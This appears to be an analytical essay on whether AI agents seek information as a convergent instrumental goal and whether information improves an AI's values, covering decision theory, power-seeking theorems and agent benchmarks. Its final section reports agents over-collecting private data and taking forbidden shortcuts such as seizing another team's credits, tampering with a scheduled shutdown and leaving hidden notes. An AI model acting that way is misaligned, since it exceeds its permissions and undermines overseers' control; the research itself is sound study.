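# Information seeking as an instrumental goal, and whether access to information improves an AI's values

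## The question and the concepts it needs

Information seeking is one of the behaviours that AI safety theorists expect from almost any capable artificial agent, whatever its goal. A system that looks for cures and a system that plays chess have very different goals, but both would do better with access to relevant information. Theorists use the term "instrumental convergence" for this tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same means.

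Developers restrict what AI systems can learn and say. They leave some text out of the training data, cut systems off from the internet, hide from them that they are being tested, and teach them to refuse certain requests. Some people expect a capable system freed from these limits to become wiser and kinder, much as they hope wide reading improves a person. Others expect only its abilities to improve. Would an AI that could read and say anything have better values, or only more ability?

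The hope that open access to information will improve an AI's values closely resembles a belief from older debates about intelligence. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes and rejects the belief that a highly intelligent machine would realise that making paperclips is a dumb goal and take up art or human happiness instead. That belief attributes the improvement to intelligence rather than to information, so the two ideas need separate treatment.

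### Two claims, each of which could be false

The improvement claim is that lifting informational restrictions tends to give a capable system better values. An informational restriction is any limit on what developers train a system on, what it can look up, what it knows about its own situation, or what it may say. A system's values are roughly the things it wants for their own sake. Its values are better, by ordinary human standards, when it cares more about others and is less willing to deceive or injure them. The claim is false if capable systems generally keep the same values or acquire worse ones when the restrictions are lifted.

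The capability claim is that lifting the restrictions only makes a system better at pursuing whatever it already values. It is false if the system's values change, whether for better or worse. If a language model became crueller after its developer stopped filtering its training text, that would count against the capability claim without supporting the improvement claim. Both claims can therefore be false at once.

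Better information can improve a system's conduct without changing its values. Suppose a medical program that aims at patients' recovery recommends a drug, but has no data showing that the drug reacts badly with another one the patient takes. If the program is given a database of drug interactions, it stops recommending the combination, but its aim has not changed. A program that aimed to sell as much of the drug as possible could use the same database to work out which patients would notice the harm. So a test of whether information improves an AI's values has to check whether the system pursues different goals when given the same facts.

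### Goals and the means they share

A final goal, which many writers call a terminal goal, is something valued for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one held only because it serves a final goal. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, gives the example of someone who donates to a charity for the poor in order to make people better off. People's well-being is the donor's final goal, and donating is an instrumental one. A donor who found out that the money was helping nobody would stop giving it, so news about the charity can change what the donor does and wants to do next without changing the donor's concern for the poor.

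Omohundro (2008) used this structure in *The Basic AI Drives* to argue that a harmless goal does not guarantee a harmless machine. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would share a number of "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the paper, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, since having more of them helps with almost any goal.

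In this early version, the knowledge a machine seeks is chiefly knowledge of itself. A machine that can rewrite its own software can make improvements that benefit it for the whole of its future, but its mistakes can last as long. Even an edit that slightly altered its goals would spoil everything that came after, judged by its current goals. The machine therefore has a reason to build a detailed model of its own workings before it changes anything. The lecture's list of basic resources doesn't include information about the outside world. Omohundro (2013) added it in *Rational agents have universal drives*, under resource acquisition, where he predicted that systems would have a motive to obtain information by trading, spying, breaking in or using better sensors. The chess robot appears again in that paper, where it needs money for chess books and tutors.

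The philosopher Bostrom (2012) gave the standard formulation of the idea in *The Superintelligent Will*. He called an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values. He discussed five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. He placed information under cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning and many kinds of information both help an agent make decisions that bring it closer to its final goal.

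Decision theory can express how much a piece of information helps as a number. The value of information is the expected result of the best decision an agent could make with the information, minus that of the best decision it could make without it. In the idealised models, information that takes no resources to obtain never has a negative value. A fact that could not change any decision has a value of zero.

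Bostrom lists many exceptions outside those models. Information takes time to gather and space to store. An agent with access to a reliable expert may need little knowledge of its own. Some agents might value ignorance of certain facts as a final goal, and others might benefit from not knowing something when they bargain or make commitments. His example from nature is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. The argument therefore predicts an interest in useful information, which is much narrower than an interest in truth in general. A machine that counts grains of sand would have no use for moral philosophy unless it helped the machine count or deal with people who might stop it.

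A machine can seek information without enjoying learning. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, compares this to airline passengers, who all buy tickets because they want to get somewhere, not because they have an independent urge to buy tickets. Humans do have a separate drive of curiosity, which the article attributes to natural selection, but a pure paperclip maximiser would calculate the value of a fact by how many more paperclips it expected to make by knowing it.

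In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to the inference in the middle of Bostrom's formulation, which goes from the claim that something would help with many goals to the claim that many agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with plenty of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He is arguing against the prediction that AI systems will seize power, but his objection also applies to information. A hospital's private records might be very useful to a research program, but whether the program would break in to read them depends on what else it values. The objection does not undermine the capability claim, which depends only on information being useful. Predictions that AI systems will go to great lengths to get information also depend on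 what else those systems value.

### What the orthogonality thesis leaves open

The reasoning so far takes an agent's final goals as given. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which goals an agent could have. It claims that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means. A brilliant agent could, for example, care only about the decimals of pi. Bostrom proposed the thesis against the expectation that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to have good goals, which someone could still hold while accepting the earlier reasoning. He allows for some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

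*Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) examines objections to the thesis that range from moral realism to the messiness of human motivation. Even if the thesis is true, it concerns only what is possible. Bostrom adds in a note that it does not imply that engineers would find it easy to give a superintelligent agent a goal of their choosing. Possible goals also may not be equally likely, and the thesis does not show which ones a given training method is likely to produce.

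Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats orthogonality and the difficulty of alignment as separate premises in the argument for catastrophic risk. Alignment is the task of giving AI systems the values people want them to have, and he thinks it is currently unclear whether this is hard. Everitt and colleagues are less cautious when they conclude from orthogonality that beneficial goals "will not emerge automatically as the system gets smarter". This conclusion follows if "automatically" means "from intelligence alone", but the thesis cannot rule out that some particular way of building intelligent systems regularly produces decent goals too.

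Orthogonality therefore defeats only an extreme version of the improvement claim, that a well-informed and intelligent system must be good. The version worth investigating is that access to information tends to improve a system's values, and testing it requires evidence about actual systems.

### Four kinds of restriction

"Access to information" covers several arrangements that work differently, and a result about one of them need not hold for the rest.

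A limit on training text takes effect before the system is finished. For instance, a developer might remove pages on how to produce dangerous viruses from a language model's training text. Developers usually do this because a model that never learned the details cannot easily reveal them, however cleverly someone asks.

Look-up limits apply to a trained system in use. A company may run an assistant without web access, so that it answers only from what it learned in training and from documents the user supplies. Companies do this to keep confidential material from leaking and to keep the assistant away from web pages where strangers have planted instructions for it. People who test these systems also have a reason to block web access, since the test answers may be online.

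Some limits on information concern the system's own situation. An evaluator who wants to know how a system behaves with free access to a company's email may build a mock office without telling the system that it is fake. As with an unannounced inspection, this is because a system that can recognise a test might behave well only during the test.

Limits on permitted output restrict what a system may say or do with what it knows. For example, an assistant may be able to explain how to make a nerve agent but refuse because its developer does not want to help a poisoner. Lifting this restriction gives users information but adds nothing to what the assistant knows. Anyone who expects the removal of refusals to improve a system's values therefore needs to explain how, since the system learns nothing from it that could make it reconsider.

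### Values in language models

Omohundro and Bostrom wrote about agents that have a goal and choose means to it. Today's language models fit that description only loosely. Tarsney says they are not particularly agentic on their own, though developers can embed them in larger programs that take an objective from a user, make a plan, carry it out and adjust it as results come in.

Developers make such models in two stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing through small adjustments after its errors. In post-training, the developer turns this predictor into an assistant by giving it sample answers to imitate, rewarding the answers that people or automatic checks prefer, and teaching it what to refuse.

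Such a system's values are less clear than a chess robot's. A purely pretrained model can continue a saint's diary or a murderer's manifesto, and neither reveals a final goal. After post-training the model behaves more consistently, but its "values" could still mean what it says it cares about, what it picks when it faces a choice, or the objective a user gave it. These can conflict. For example, a model may condemn deception when asked about it directly and then deceive during a long task. Researchers mostly measure what models tend to choose or refuse, which can change with the wording of the question. These measurements are evidence about values, but weaker evidence than knowledge of a goal would be. Thorstad notes that it may not even be obvious that artificial agents are well modelled as having goals and optimising them.

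Language models also require a distinction that the classical argument could ignore, between information that reaches a system that already has values and information that helps form those values. If a finished agent whose only final goal is to win at chess is given an ethics textbook, it will search the book for whatever helps at chess. It also has a reason to prevent the book from changing its goal, since a future self that cared about something else would win fewer games. This is Bostrom's argument that agents will tend to protect their final goals. He allows exceptions, including an agent that already wants to become the sort of agent that is motivated by compassion. Such an agent might develop better values by reading the book, but only because it already had that wish.

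When the same textbook is used to pretrain a language model, however, the model has no settled goal against which to judge the book's worth. Training adjusts the network to predict the book's sentences, which may change what the finished model tends to do, for better or worse. The argument from instrumental convergence does not apply to this process, because it begins with an agent that already wants something. Bostrom did consider that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit the original's motivations. Training on human writing is a much looser form of copying, and how much of anyone's motivation it transfers is an open question.

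The published argument closest to the improvement claim concerns this kind of value formation. Thorstad argues that dramatically wrong goals are more likely in simple systems, which learn from a formal reward in a narrow environment, than in a system whose training text covers nearly all areas of human knowledge. A well-known simple agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. He points out that any current language model can explain why that is a mistake. He also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving every living human a tumour to speed up the research. Its answer was no and included the right moral reasons.

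This is weak evidence. The model answered a hypothetical question in conversation, where refusing had no consequences. Its answer shows that it can recognise the moral objection, but it doesn't show whether a system built on the model would act on that objection halfway through a real research project. GPT-4o had also been through both stages of training, so its reply might come more from the text it was first trained on or more from the later training in how an assistant should answer. Finding out which would require training models that differ in that initial text and in as little else as possible.

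## A free observation offered to agents with different goals

Once an agent has a settled goal, we can calculate with simple arithmetic how much a piece of information is worth to it. Suppose a shipment is at either a northern depot, with probability 0.6, or a southern one, with probability 0.4. An agent has one truck and can send it to only one depot. Before the agent decides, someone offers to tell it for free where the shipment is.

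Four agents receive this offer. One wants to deliver the shipment to its owner and another wants to destroy it, so both need the truck to arrive at the right depot. A third wants to keep the truck away from the shipment, perhaps because it suspects the driver of theft. The fourth wants the truck in the north and doesn't care about the shipment. Each counts success as 1 and failure as 0.

| Goal | Best choice without the information | Chance of success without it | Chance of success with it | Gain |
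|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the shipment | Send the truck north | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Destroy the shipment | Send the truck north | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Keep the truck away from the shipment | Send the truck south | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Have the truck in the north | Send the truck north | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Three of the agents gain exactly 0.4 from learning the same fact. The agent that wants the truck in the north gains nothing, because it would send the truck there whatever it learned. Which agent learns the fact matters a great deal to the shipment's owner, since it raises the chance of delivery from 0.6 to 1 if the delivery agent learns it, and raises the chance of losing the goods by the same amount if the destroyer does. Learning the fact doesn't change what any of the agents want.

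Imperfect information can still be worth having. If the informant is right 80% of the time, wherever the shipment is, the delivery agent succeeds 80% of the time by following the tip, which is a gain of 0.2. If the informant is right only 55% of the time, following the tip is worse than always sending the truck north, so the agent would ignore it and neither gain nor lose by listening.

### Good's theorem

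The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, in general, an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to lose by making a free observation before it acts. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and its history. Good was responding to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about betting on a horse, Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given many further facts about the race. If a probability is a logical relation between a statement and a body of evidence, as some philosophers hold, then both figures are correct. Ayer asked why a bettor should prefer the one based on more evidence.

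Good's answer was that the bettor can expect to make better decisions with it. Others had found this argument before him. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a two-page note, still unpublished when Brian Skyrms found it in an archive in 1986, and Leonard Savage had included a proof in a 1954 book. Torsell also points to a 1931 paper in which the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson makes a closely related argument about repeated bets.

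The theorem assumes that the agent chooses whatever maximises its expected utility and updates its probabilities by conditioning on what it observes. It also assumes that the observation is free, and that making it doesn't affect the events that the success of the agent's choices depends on. For the proof, let f(a, r) be the probability that the observation has result r, multiplied by the utility the agent would expect from act a after seeing r.

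1. Without the observation, the expected utility of an act is the sum of f(a, r) over all the possible results. The agent picks the act with the largest sum, so it expects max_a Σ_r f(a, r).
2. With the observation, the agent can pick a different act for each result. It expects Σ_r max_a f(a, r).
3. Let b be the act it would have picked without looking. For each result r, the best act is at least as good as b, because b is one of the acts available. So max_a f(a, r) ≥ f(b, r).
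4. Adding this up over all the results gives Σ_r max_a f(a, r) ≥ Σ_r f(b, r), and the right-hand side is what the agent expected without the observation.

In other words, the expectation of the maximum is at least the maximum of the expectations. For the delivery agent, sending the truck north contributes 0.6 if the answer is "north" and nothing if it is "south", while sending it south contributes nothing if the answer is "north" and 0.4 if it is "south". The agent that looks can choose the better act for each answer, so it expects 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The agent that doesn't look has to choose the same act for both answers, so it can expect at most 0.6.

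The two sides are equal when the same act is best, or tied for best, after every result. Torsell's claim that the gain is strict unless the set of best acts is the same for every result is slightly too strong. If the informant is right exactly 60% of the time, a "north" tip leaves north as the only best choice and a "south" tip leaves a tie. The sets differ, but the agent can do just as well by sending the truck north every time, so it gains nothing from the tip.

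Good's result also covers information that an agent already has but hasn't consulted. He argued that looking something up in one's own records is an observation, so it is worth doing as long as it uses negligible resources. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the theorem to uncertain evidence. A blurred photograph of the northern depot might make the delivery agent more confident that the shipment is there without making it certain of anything, and the agent still can't expect to do worse by looking at the photograph.

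In this calculation, facts about what people want count the same as any other facts. A common reaction is that a sufficiently smart AI would know what its designers wanted, and Turner (2022) agrees in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that it may well know. He takes an example from Marvin Minsky in which an AI whose only aim is to prove a mathematical conjecture turns the whole planet into computing resources. The AI may correctly predict that humans would disapprove, but this doesn't make the plan any worse at producing a proof. Similarly, the destroyer in the truck example gains nothing from learning how much the owner loves the goods, unless this helps it predict what the owner will do. An agent whose final goal is information, such as a machine built to be maximally curious, would want the fact anyway.

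### Agents with randomly chosen goals

Good's theorem is about one agent at a time, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about agents with many different goals. Tarsney connects them by asking what an agent would do if its goals were random. He represents its situation as a decision tree in which the agent chooses the branch at some points and chance determines it at others. Every path ends in one of finitely many outcomes, of which there are at least three. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each choice point, so each strategy produces a lottery, meaning a probability for every outcome.

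A utility function represents the agent's goals by giving each outcome a number between 0 and 1. Tarsney assumes very little about how likely different utility functions are. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes must give an equally likely function, so that no outcome is favored in advance. Every range of utility functions must have a probability above zero. Functions that value all outcomes equally have probability zero, since an agent with one would in effect have no goals. If two options are equally good, the agent chooses between them at random.

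He then calls an option weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose it as the alternative, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

Tarsney's results concern power, by which he means the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries. On his simplest definition, inclusion, one position gives the agent more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Proposition 1 is that power in this sense is strictly but not absolutely convergent. The agent can't do worse with the larger set, because it can still choose whatever it would have chosen from the smaller one. The added lottery is also better than everything in the smaller set under some utility functions, and there is some chance that the agent has one of them.

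A more demanding definition, interiority, requires the larger set of lotteries to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. Power of this kind is absolutely convergent (Proposition 2), because from any lottery in the smaller set, the agent can now move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will want to do so.

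Free information gives an agent power because it adds options without removing any. An agent that looks can still act as it would have without looking, so every lottery it could have had remains available. It can also choose strategies that depend on what it learns. In the truck example, an uninformed agent can send the truck north, send it south or choose at random. An informed agent can also send the truck wherever the shipment is, or wherever it isn't. Proposition 1 therefore applies, and a random agent is more likely than not to accept the information.

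The truck and the shipment can each end up in the north or the south, and a random agent has a preferred destination for the truck for each location of the shipment. Leaving ties aside, the four combinations of these preferences are equally likely. In two of them, the information is useful because the agent wants the truck either with the shipment or away from it. In the other two, the agent wants the truck in the same place regardless, so it is indifferent to the offer. If indifferent agents toss a coin, half of them will look, along with all the agents that find the information useful, which makes 75% of random agents.

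Proposition 2 doesn't apply here, although Tarsney presents the two propositions together as covering information acquisition. The shipment is in the north with probability 0.6 whatever the agent does, so looking can't expand the set of lotteries in every direction. Information about something the agent can't influence will often have this limitation. But in more complicated situations, nearly every random agent can gain from looking. With ten depots and ten possible destinations for the truck, there is only a one-in-a-billion chance that the same destination is best wherever the shipment is.

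Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, had already proved a related result, that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options available. They studied agents that move between states and collect rewards, and they measured a state's power by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state gets 1/2 on average, while an agent that can pick the better of two states and stay there gets 2/3. Agents in this model already know what state they are in, so the result concerns options rather than learning.

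Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One tool lets an agent rule out any one of them and get one of the other nine at random. Another lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that is happy with all but one outcome is certain to get one it likes if it uses the first tool, and has about a 0.92 chance with the second. If an agent wants only one particular outcome, its chance of getting it is about 0.11 with the first tool and 0.25 with the second.

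The same problem arises when an agent must choose between sources of information. A list of dangerous roads would suit an agent that mainly wants to avoid disaster, and a map to a single treasure would suit one that cares only about that treasure. We can predict from the convergence argument that both agents would accept either source for free, but we would need to know more about an agent's goals to predict which source it would give up resources to get.

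### When an agent would rather not look

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" when stated without its assumptions. Several kinds of exception show how much those assumptions matter.

The most common exception is information that isn't free. The delivery agent should refuse to pay 0.5 for an answer that raises its chance of success by 0.4. Delay can also be a drawback. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Improving its mind first would be irrational, because that would delay the milk. In the truck example, even a tiny fee would lead the random agents that were indifferent to the information to turn it down, so the proportion that look would fall from 75% to a little under half.

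Information can also be harmful when other people know that an agent has it. Hirshleifer (1971) studied how public information can destroy opportunities to share risk. For instance, two farmers might know that a flood will ruin one of their harvests, with even odds for each. If they agree to share whatever survives, each can be sure of half a harvest. But if a forecast reveals which field will flood before they agree, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. Both farmers may therefore prefer that nobody sees the forecast. A similar problem would arise if only one farmer read it and the other noticed, because any offer to share from the farmer who read it would look suspicious.

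Gallow describes a stranger case in which an agent gives something up to avoid learning a prediction about itself. The agent wants only paperclips, and someone has studied its program and predicted without error whether it will give up one paperclip at the end of the game. If the prediction was yes, the agent received 100 paperclips in advance. It can now hand over 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction.

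If the agent hears the prediction, giving up a paperclip can no longer benefit it, so it will refuse. The predictor will have foreseen this and given it nothing. If the agent stays ignorant, giving up the paperclip would be good news about the prediction. Gallow supposes that the agent chooses whatever it would be gladdest to learn it had chosen, so it gives up the paperclip and ends with 100 − 91 = 9. An agent that could commit itself in advance would not need to give up paperclips to stay ignorant. It could hear the prediction, give up one paperclip anyway and finish with 99.

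Some agents don't maximise expected utility. Peter Wakker (1988) showed that this can make them averse to free information, and Lara Buchak (2010) examined the case of agents that give extra weight to the risk of bad outcomes. Suppose the shipment is equally likely to be in the north or the south, but the road south is closed. The agent can send its truck north, which is worth 1 if the shipment is there and 0 otherwise, or sell its claim to the shipment for a guaranteed 0.5. An informant who is right three times out of four offers a free tip.

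A risk-averse agent might value a gamble by starting with the worst result and adding each possible improvement multiplied by the square of the probability of getting at least that much. After a "north" tip, it would value sending the truck at 0.75², or about 0.56, and would send it because selling is worth only 0.5. After a "south" tip, it would sell. Before the agent hears the tip, this plan gives it 0 with probability 1/8, 0.5 with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability 3/8. It values the plan at 0.5 × 0.875² + 0.5 × 0.375², or about 0.45, which is less than the 0.5 it gets by selling immediately, so it refuses the tip. An expected-utility maximiser would value the same plan at 0.625 and accept the tip.

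Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele (2016) discuss a related exception for agents that don't have exact probabilities. Suppose a bet on a fair coin costs 0.4 and pays 1 for heads, for an expected gain of 0.1. There is also a yes-or-no question for which the agent considers any probability of yes from 0 to 1 reasonable. Someone offers to tell the agent whether the coin "matches" the answer, meaning heads and yes or tails and no. Whether it hears that they match or that they don't, the agent must then treat heads as being just as uncertain as the answer to the question. An agent that judges bets by their worst reasonable probability would now reject the bet, so it may prefer not to hear.

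The last exception concerns agents whose goals may change when they learn something. Tarsney assumes his agents are certain this won't happen. If the delivery agent thinks opening the file on the shipment might make it want to keep the truck away, it has to weigh that risk against the benefit of knowing where the shipment is. Its chance of delivering the shipment is 0.6 if it doesn't look. If it looks, the chance is 1 minus the probability that its goal changes, so it should leave the file closed if that probability is above 0.4.

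Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to guard their goals in this way. If they are right, an agent might open the file and end up with different goals without making any mistake about means and ends. This is the one exception that could support the claim that information improves an AI's values, since reading the file would change what the agent values. But nothing in the example makes the change an improvement, because a file that could turn a delivery agent into an obstructive one could also do the reverse.

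### What Gallow and Thorstad deny

Gallow tests Bostrom's list of convergent goals by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are random. He finds that Sia is somewhat biased towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that allow more choices later and, in many decisions, choices that preserve its desires. He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or more resources. The bias towards having more choices doesn't imply a bias towards staying alive. For example, if Sia can either stop in safety or play Russian roulette repeatedly, with the option to stop after each round it survives, playing offers more possible choices.

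Gallow doubts that cognitive enhancement is a convergent goal because Sia can't predict what it would choose with a better mind, which leaves more to chance. Bostrom counted information as part of cognitive enhancement, but Gallow's reason doesn't apply to a simple observation before a known set of choices. If Sia looks for the shipment, it can choose a destination for each answer, which gives it four plans instead of two. The bias Gallow describes towards having more choices later therefore gives Sia some reason to look.

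The bias is weaker than in Tarsney's model because Gallow lets Sia care about the act of looking itself. Sia might prefer not to know what the future holds. Suppose that Sia's utility for each possible result, including whether it looked, is an independent draw from the same bell curve. In the truck example, it would then look about 57% of the time, compared with 75% in Tarsney's model. Neither figure would justify much confidence about what one particular agent will do.

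Gallow also argues against predictions that agents will go to great lengths for information. Like Thorstad, he doubts that agents will pursue everything that would help them. His reason is that the pursuit itself has downsides. Some people reply that these downsides would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the downsides are small is already assuming something about the agent's desires. But doubts about these downsides give no reason to think Sia would refuse useful documents that someone handed it for free.

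Thorstad mainly addresses an even stronger prediction, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain values so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He doesn't discuss information seeking. An agent could look up every fact it can find for free and still be unwilling to harm anyone to learn another, so rejecting Catastrophic Goal Pursuit doesn't affect the truck example.

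One of his objections does affect the 75% figure. Arguments about what most goals favour often depend on the assumption that an agent's preferences could easily have been swapped around. Thorstad gives the example of someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. It doesn't follow that this person could easily have valued helping her at −100 and robbing her at 1. Adding blackmail and murder to the options doesn't make a preference for crime more likely either. An AI system's goals come from its training, so a count of random goals may be a poor guide to the goals it will have.

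Thorstad also shows that these counts depend on how the options are described. Turner and colleagues represent being shut down as a single state that an agent can't leave, which is why an agent does better by avoiding it under most reward functions. Thorstad replaces that state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where an agent can count sheep forever. By the same theorem, an agent now does better by going to Dreamland under most reward functions. The figure of one in a billion for the ten depots has the same weakness. If the ten destinations were ten parking spaces at one depot, few actual agents would care which one the truck used, and a count of random goals would exaggerate how many agents wanted the information.

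Good's theorem avoids these problems because it doesn't use random goals. It applies separately to each agent that meets its assumptions, however that agent got its goals. Thorstad thinks imperfect training data and an imperfect capacity for moral learning would be enough for a superintelligent system to conclude that disempowering humanity was worse than shutting itself down. This claim is about how a system acquires its values, which the theorem doesn't cover.

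### What looking for information reveals about goals

If agents with very different goals seek information, then seeing an agent do so should barely change anyone's opinion of its goals. Bayes' rule shows by how much. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to be benign or harmful, and that benign agents look for information 95% of the time while harmful agents do so 90% of the time. These numbers are invented, since how often real AI agents look has to be measured. After seeing the agent look, the probability that it is benign is

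0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

An observer who started at 50% should therefore move to about 51%. Seeing an agent decline to look would be stronger evidence. Only 5% of benign agents and 10% of harmful ones decline, so the probability that the agent is benign would fall to about 33%. The direction of both updates depends entirely on the invented numbers and would reverse if harmful agents were slightly more likely to look.

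Watching for longer doesn't necessarily help, because repeated searches by the same agent are not independent. Starting from even odds, an observer would need about 41 independent observations of an agent looking for information to become 90% confident that it was benign. But if a harmful agent has a general habit of looking things up, its fortieth search is almost certain once the observer has seen the first thirty-nine, so it adds almost no evidence about whether the agent is benign.

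What an agent searches for can be better evidence of its goals than the fact that it searches. If 2% of benign agents and 40% of harmful agents would search for the hours when a depot has no guard, seeing that search would reduce the probability that an agent was benign from 50% to about 5%. What an agent will do to get information can also be evidence, because an agent that injures a guard to read a delivery schedule has shown how little it cares about the guard. But harmful agents don't always need suspicious information. In the truck example, the destroyer only had to ask where the shipment was, and the delivery agent asked the same question.

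## AI agents that looked for information they were not given

The previous section used invented figures for how often benign and harmful agents look for information. Researchers have begun to measure what language-model agents do when they have tools such as a file reader or a command line. An agent that has a goal and reasons about how to achieve it should look for information that would help, use what it finds, and not look for information that couldn't help. Current agents behave this way only some of the time.

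### Agents that collect more than they need

The most direct measurements concern private data. In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents 1,182 tasks with synthetic records, in areas such as healthcare, finance and law. They decided in advance the minimum information an agent needed for each task, then checked whether its tools had returned any personal data beyond that. In one task, the agent needed two laboratory results from a patient's record. It could request only those two fields or the whole record, which also contained the patient's national identity number and home address. Nobody tried to trick the agents, and every task could be completed without the extra data.

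All ten agents collected data they didn't need, in anywhere from 6.8% of tasks for Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, to 52.0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Agents that completed more tasks also tended to collect more unneeded data (rank correlation 0.82). When Zhang and colleagues counted only completed tasks, the rates for those two models were 7.6% and 53.9%, so the gap has little to do with some agents giving up early and having fewer chances to open anything. Completing many tasks doesn't require so much collecting, since OpenAI's GPT-5.1 completed almost as many as Claude Sonnet 4 but collected unneeded data in 20.6% of all tasks.

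Zhang and colleagues also gave five of the agents a privacy instruction. It lowered their rates by 4 to 13 percentage points, but each agent's rate stayed above half its original level.

These agents may not have wanted the patient's address. Asking for the whole record is shorter than listing fields, and it avoids a second request if the first is too narrow. The agents also didn't know which details the researchers had classed as unnecessary, which included any that were useful only for confirmation or context. By Good's theorem, an agent that puts no weight on the patient's privacy can't expect to do worse by taking such details when getting them takes no extra effort. But an agent that asked for everything out of careless habit would make the same requests.

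### Agents that ignore what they find

Agents also sometimes fail to use information they find, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, put complete solutions to tasks where agents were likely to come across them. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. Agents built on three models came across the file in 79–81% of runs, but they opened it, ran it or otherwise referred to it in only 37–50%.

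The difference was larger in AppWorld, where agents handle emails, notes and calendars in simulated apps. Its help text described a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". This text appeared in 97.5% of runs with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and the model used the command in 0.5% of runs.

On a benchmark of software repairs, Engländer and colleagues gave some agents a file editor as well as a command line. In every configuration, agents with the editor were less likely to use a solution they had seen. Some agents may have left a solution alone because using it would be cheating, but that doesn't explain the difference, since having an editor doesn't make using the solution any more like cheating. Engländer and colleagues conjecture that the agents with the editor started editing without first examining their surroundings.

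With more reasoning, gpt-oss-120b used the file in Terminal-Bench more often. When it had seen the file, it used it 18% of the time at the lowest reasoning setting and 46% at the highest. In AppWorld it hardly ever used the solution at any setting. Engländer and colleagues also trained one copy of a model on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of terminal tasks, then tested both in AppWorld. The copy trained on AppWorld completed more tasks on its first attempt (44.2% against 34.5%) but used the solution command less often (3.7% against 6.3%).

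All three models in this study are weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which may make better use of what they find.

### Shortcuts through the rules

Neither study compares cases where the same information is useful with cases where it is useless. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) makes that comparison for other kinds of behaviour. It uses seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits. The agent can scale down services and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

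The other shortcuts were to pass an audit by transferring funds into a restricted reserve, submit a job under someone else's account, override a maintenance pause, disable the cost controls on a training run, tamper with the scheduled shutdown of a machine, and leave hidden notes for future sessions. Programs then checked the files and services to see whether the agent had used the shortcut.

None of the seven tasks measures information gathering. The hidden notes come closest, but they are a way of keeping information rather than finding it. The agents read policies, logs and manuals while working, but this didn't count towards their scores. The benchmark is therefore evidence about whether agents respond to usefulness in general, and it applies to information seeking only by analogy.

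Ten models attempted every task three times in each of eight variants, for 1,680 runs in total. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues give the counts for variants A and H, and the other counts can be calculated from the total and the differences they report.

| Variant | Conditions | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Shortcut forbidden but useful, official route open | 4 (1.9%) |
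| B | As A, with monitoring | 6 (2.9%) |
| C | As A, with vague rules | 14 (6.7%) |
| D | As A, with critical stakes | 4 (1.9%) |
| E | As D, with existential framing | 3 (1.4%) |
| F | Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 (8.1%) |
| G | Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 (0.5%) |
| H | As A, with the official route blocked | 37 (17.6%) |

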